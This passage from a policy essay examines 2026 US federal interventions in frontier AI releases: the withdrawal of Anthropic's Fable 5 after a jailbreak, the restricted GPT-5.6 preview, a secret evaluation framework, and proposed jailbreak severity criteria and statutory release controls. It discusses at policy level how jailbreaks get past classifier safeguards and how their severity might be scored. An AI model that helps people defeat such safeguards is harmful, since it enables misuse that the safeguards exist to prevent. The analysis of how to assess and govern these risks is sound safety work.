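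The return came with terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote to Anthropic that it had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. None of these terms sets a score that a later model would have to reach.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, which it had been showing to the government for about a month. On 25 June news emerged that the administration wanted a limited release, and the next day OpenAI began a preview for a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the first group to about 20.

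OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public, writing that it had told the government about the partners' participation and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff much the same in a memo described in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. Nair (2026), writing for Reuters, relayed a report that Commerce had approved the release after further government tests. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

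The official was right about the executive order, which created no power to approve a release. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic's most capable models had been offline because of an export control directive. In those circumstances, a company has good reason to comply with a request even if it is voluntary.

### What criterion the government applied

The administration published no test, cut-off or definition for any of these decisions, and it has kept the later framework private too.

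| Federal action | Known criterion | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Designating a covered frontier model | A threshold for hacking ability | Nothing: the benchmarking process is classified |
| Order against Fable 5, 12 June | Apparently, a jailbreak | Only Anthropic's account of it |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, late June | "Mythos-like" ability, according to an unnamed source | Nothing: nobody defined the term |
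| Framework presented in August | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | Only press reports, in which neither term has a clear definition |

Of the first two criteria, the benchmark measures the model's hacking ability, while a jailbreak is a failure of its safeguards. A developer can test hacking ability before release, but somebody may find a new jailbreak at any time afterwards. Anthropic had warned at the launch that people would find some jailbreaks. If any jailbreak justifies a recall, no release is safe from recall, and Anthropic argued that such a standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

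The government also did not appear to treat similar models alike. On 22 June, between the two interventions, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work that rivalled Mythos in ability. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) notes that the update drew far less political pushback, which left it unclear what had triggered the action against Anthropic. The difference may have been reasonable, since OpenAI aimed its model at security companies and researchers, while Fable 5 was open to the public. But the government had not published a criterion, so outsiders could not tell whether that was the reason.

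### Criticism of case-by-case approval

In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports stronger rules for AI, criticised the approach because officials could use opaque, case-by-case decisions to favour one company or gain leverage on other issues. He also worried that the White House would misunderstand what made Mythos unusual and demand that developers eliminate jailbreaks, which may be impossible. But he took the limits on GPT-5.6 as evidence that the policy wasn't simply an attack on Anthropic.

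He also points out that the approach controls the wrong stage if the aim is to slow dangerous development, because OpenAI could keep training the next model while the public waited for the current one. He estimates that American companies were about nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-month wait for each release would cut their lead in publicly available models to seven months without changing their lead inside the laboratory. Limiting who could use the model also could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks later.

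The main defence is that the danger was new. A source told Axios, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that the administration stepped in because of GPT-5.6's abilities and wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. The source denied that the government was taking a stricter approach in general. Officials had ordered a formal process only that month, and it wasn't due until August, but a government that believes a model could help foreign hackers can't reasonably wait two months to act.

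I find that a fair defence of a short delay.

 It is a weaker defence of what followed, because the framework that officials presented to companies on 4 August remained secret.

### The framework that companies had to remember

Participants at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so companies are relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know which models the document covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

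There is a case for some secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems. Hidden tests are also harder for developers to train towards, as with Google DeepMind's assurance evaluations. These reasons justify hiding the test questions, but the government could still publish the kind of ability it tests for, the consequences of a high score, and a way to appeal.

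Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. These are sensible protections against theft and misuse inside the company. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which makes the tests more realistic but means staff may already have used the model for months by then.

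The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap, because a developer can withdraw a model such as Fable 5 within hours but can't recall weights that people have already copied. Mowshowitz predicted in June that open models would match Mythos within about a year. The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models cause before release, though the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier.

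### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic drew a practical lesson from the dispute over Fable 5. Developers and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was, so they couldn't agree on when one called for action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
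- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

The scale reflects how Anthropic's classifiers work. They block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones and, as a safety margin, some that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets a request in that margin through and does little damage. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic placed the Amazon finding in the safety margin. Officials who saw only that a safeguard had failed could easily have thought the finding was more serious.

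The four scores still have to be combined into a decision. If testers rate each criterion from 1 to 5, a well-known jailbreak that anyone can use, but that reveals only what older models would also reveal, might score 1, 1, 5 and 5. A secret, difficult jailbreak that unlocks every hacking ability might score 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both sets of scores add up to 12 and multiply to 25, but the second jailbreak would be very dangerous in the hands of a patient state, while the first can safely wait. A usable scale would need an extra condition, such as ignoring any jailbreak with no capability gain and escalating any that is nearly universal.

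The first criterion also shifts over time because it compares the jailbreak with tools already available. The same technique scores lower once competitors release stronger models. This is the marginal-risk problem again, and a government concerned with total danger might want a fixed baseline.

Anthropic has specified its response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It would start introducing countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. The proposal leaves open which score, if any, should lead a government to order a recall.

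### Detailed rules or general principles

European and state law leave the thresholds to developers partly because nobody is sure where to set them. *From Principles to Rules* compares regulating by broad principles with regulating by specific rules. A principle might state that advanced models should be safe and secure, whereas a rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities using a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know what companies should do, but they cost more to enforce. Lawmakers can make each requirement as general or as specific as they choose.

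A rule based on hacking ability can become outdated quickly. Suppose the best model can complete one-hour hacking tasks, and lawmakers require identity checks for any model that can complete eight-hour tasks. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated, models would reach eight hours in about 14 months, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to final approval.

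Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, building regulators' expertise quickly, and making the law more detailed as knowledge improves. They based this on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accepted that more detailed rules may be better if those assumptions are wrong.

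The EU's approach is close to this recommendation. It uses a precise rule to decide which models to examine and a principle, acceptable risk, to decide what developers may do with them. The state laws also start from general duties, but they do less to ensure that anyone judges whether a developer's thresholds are good enough.

The federal interventions don't fit on the spectrum. Even when a principle is vague, a company knows what it is and can argue that it has complied, whereas the order Anthropic received didn't explain what had gone wrong. The episode also tests another of the seven assumptions, that leading developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Anthropic coped, and its staff worked closely with officials for two weeks. A smaller developer that wasn't invited to the August meeting would have found it much harder.

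### Amodei's plan for a power to block

In its June statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. At the end of November, in the essay that announced Anthropic's own delay, Amodei described what such a law might contain. Mathur summarises the plan:

- **Risk assessments:** developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally.
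- **Mandatory tests:** government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and evaluators with access like an employee's would examine the company's practices.
- **A power to block:** regulators could stop a commercial release, a training run or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable.
- **Capability thresholds:** the law would forbid developers from training or deploying a model that passed specified thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.
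- **A waiting period:** for 60 to 90 days, a significantly more capable new model could not contribute to research on its successors.

This would give the government more power than it used in June, when it interrupted access to a finished model but did not restrict training. Developers would know the thresholds in advance and could no longer avoid them by changing their own policies. Amodei argues that voluntary promises aren't enough because one careless company could endanger everyone. A law would also remove the competitive disadvantage of stopping, at least among the companies it covers.

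The 90-day waiting period could cancel out most of a leading company's advantage. It is also much longer than Anthropic's own 14-day experiment, though Amodei says the company could extend that. The law would also have to define "significantly" more capable, or a developer could avoid the waiting period by releasing a series of small improvements.

Capability thresholds written into a statute could also become outdated. One solution would be for the law to fix the duty to stop and the right to appeal, and let a regulator set and update the thresholds in public. The law would also have to state who bears the burden of proof when the tests are inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4.
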